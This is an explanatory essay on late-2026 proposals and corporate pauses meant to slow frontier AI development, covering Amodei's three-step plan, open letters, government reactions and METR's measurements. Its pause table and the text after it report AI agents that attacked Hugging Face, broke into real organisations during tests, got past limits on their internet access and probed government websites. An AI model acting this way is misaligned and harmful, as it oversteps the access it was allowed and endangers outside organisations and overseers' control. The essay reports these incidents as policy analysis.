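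In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China make a deal before the United States seriously regulates its own companies. A few weeks after publishing it, Lifland and colleagues changed their minds and argued that it may be good to regulate American companies first. They think this would slow China as well, because Chinese companies train their models partly on the answers of American models and could steal any better algorithms and models that American companies developed. That argument is convincing if copying explains most of China's progress, but much less so if Chinese researchers would have made the same discoveries themselves.

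One reader of Plan A thought its politics were the weakest part, because the scenario requires that by 2028 American leaders think about AI much as safety researchers do. The reader also wondered why a government that feared superintelligence, with elections to win and unpopular companies to regulate, wouldn't take the companies over. This seems a fair objection to any plan in which a government takes AI seriously enough to sign a treaty but leaves AI in private hands.

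*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps, starting with the least demanding. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that people can verify any later promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Some of this needs government help because it is "legally challenging", presumably under competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to produce less. In the third step, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

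He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he thinks companies can build it safely. thezvi would like him to say whether he would still oppose a pause that included everyone, since only the first reason depends on who else would stop.

### Letters and promises before the summer of 2026

The first well-known call for a slowdown was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute in March 2023. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk, who started his own AI company the same year. No leading laboratory announced such a pause.

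Amodei thinks the letter made little sense at the time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so he compares studying their dangers to learning human psychology from bacteria. He now considers current models a "gold mine" for safety research. He is probably right that researchers would have learned less from a pause in 2023 than from one now. But a pause would also have given governments six months to prepare, and they still hadn't agreed on a way to slow AI by the time he wanted them to have one.

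In October 2025 the same institute published a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Its signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement set no end date. It also named no institution to enforce the ban. MIRI published its draft treaty a month later.

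Anthropic had made the most concrete promise to pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy said it would stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is the clearest evidence that conditional pauses are unreliable when a company writes its own conditions, because Anthropic weakened the condition just as its AI was approaching the abilities that might have triggered it.

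In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing automated AI research. They wanted the ability to slow down, which is a smaller request than a slowdown, but it was still unusual for so many people to ask for possible limits on their own employers.

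### What the companies paused

| Company | What it paused | Circumstances | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited longer |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Outside tests of hacking ability and some riskier training | Its models had broken into real organisations during tests | Several weeks |
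| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and testing of its most capable models | An agent in training had got past limits on its internet access | No end date announced at the time |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | The initial training of its next frontier model | None, according to Amodei | At least six weeks |

OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the Press Trust of India linked the September pause to the escaped agent, while the Associated Press linked it to attempts by OpenAI's agents to probe government websites during the summer.

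The first three pauses were responses to accidents, not attempts to delay the industry, even if they slowed work. OpenAI later cited a "real competitive cost" in arguing for common standards, under which a careful company wouldn't fall behind. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces that argument partly to an essay from 22 November by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who asked developers to agree on measures of progress.

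The fourth pause is closer to a deliberate slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had put off training its next model from November to January. He said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision and that the delay would last longer if safety and security hadn't improved enough by then. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the delay let the company find and fix over 18,000 security problems.

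Not everybody believes this account. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, and had given protection against theft as the reason. The article quotes a critic who suspects that the company missed its schedule and then presented the delay as restraint. But better security is a good reason to delay a model, and Amodei gives it as one of his reasons, so the prospectus doesn't really conflict with his account. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have been ready to train in November.

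Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the public until it gets better at detecting misuse. This protects people from criminals but needn't slow research, and may free up chips for it. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that in September Musk supported Amodei but expected research to continue at the same pace, with companies keeping new abilities to themselves.

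The promise of embedded evaluators has progressed further than the rest of Amodei's plan. OpenAI has made the same promise, and Anthropic has started working with METR and the consulting firm Accenture. But thezvi reports that the evaluators aren't being shown everything an employee would see, because the companies want to protect trade secrets. The evaluators' limited access makes every other promise harder to check, including the 14-day wait.

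### Governments and their critics

Within days, Trump rejected the call to slow down. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's essay an attempt to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei had given it some grounds for this, since he also wants to stop China from buying advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A government is unlikely to trust a proposal for joint restraint from people who are trying to keep its companies behind.

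In September, the two governments did set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord has no legal force, and none of those measures limits how fast a company may develop AI.

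Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has disagreed with Amodei all year about China and openly available models, according to Michael Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026). Those disputes are partly about whether a slowdown could work. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no government can make everyone wait 90 days before using it for research, and a government that wants to cap computing power has to know where the chips are. Nvidia also earns its money by selling those chips. Mark Zuckerberg told the companies to police themselves without forming a cartel, and David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, said that if Amodei truly believes AI could end humanity, he has no business running Anthropic.

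Others think Amodei asks for far too little. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also create a Cabinet-level agency for AI. More calls for stronger measures came in November. Paul Christiano asked for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Common Dreams reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari said Congress couldn't wait until 2027 to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and that Sanders also called for a national moratorium on data centres. The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian wanted companies to stop training frontier models immediately while the United States negotiated with China. Casar replied to Amodei's second essay on the day it appeared, saying "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts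 and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, so some of these proposals may at least get a vote. But Trump could veto any bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house. A speed limit that some AI companies support probably has a better chance than a ban they all oppose. Amodei wants a federal law to set only a minimum, so that states could go further, and thezvi agrees.

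### Has anything slowed progress?

METR examined Anthropic from August to October, while Amodei was calling for restraint, and found that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as before. Progress might have been even faster without the August pause. The decision to postpone the next model came too late to show up in METR's results.

Even a complete stop would have been hard to detect. If Anthropic works at twice its old pace for 46 weeks of a year and does nothing for the other six, its average pace is

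2 × 46 ÷ 52 = 1.8

times the old one. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, so it couldn't have told that apart from an uninterrupted doubling. The actual effect will be smaller, because the company hasn't stopped. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and makes up for some of the delay.

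Other companies gave no sign of slowing down together. Google released four Gemini 4 models between the middle of October and 18 November. Anthropic itself released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. An Anthropic manager said the company had "called for pacing, not pausing". All these models were probably well under way by September, so their releases are a poor measure of research speed, but they are hardly evidence of a slowdown.

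Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It may well be substantial for Anthropic's position, but the date of AGI depends on the first developer to build it. If another company was already level with Anthropic, the delay may not have changed that date.
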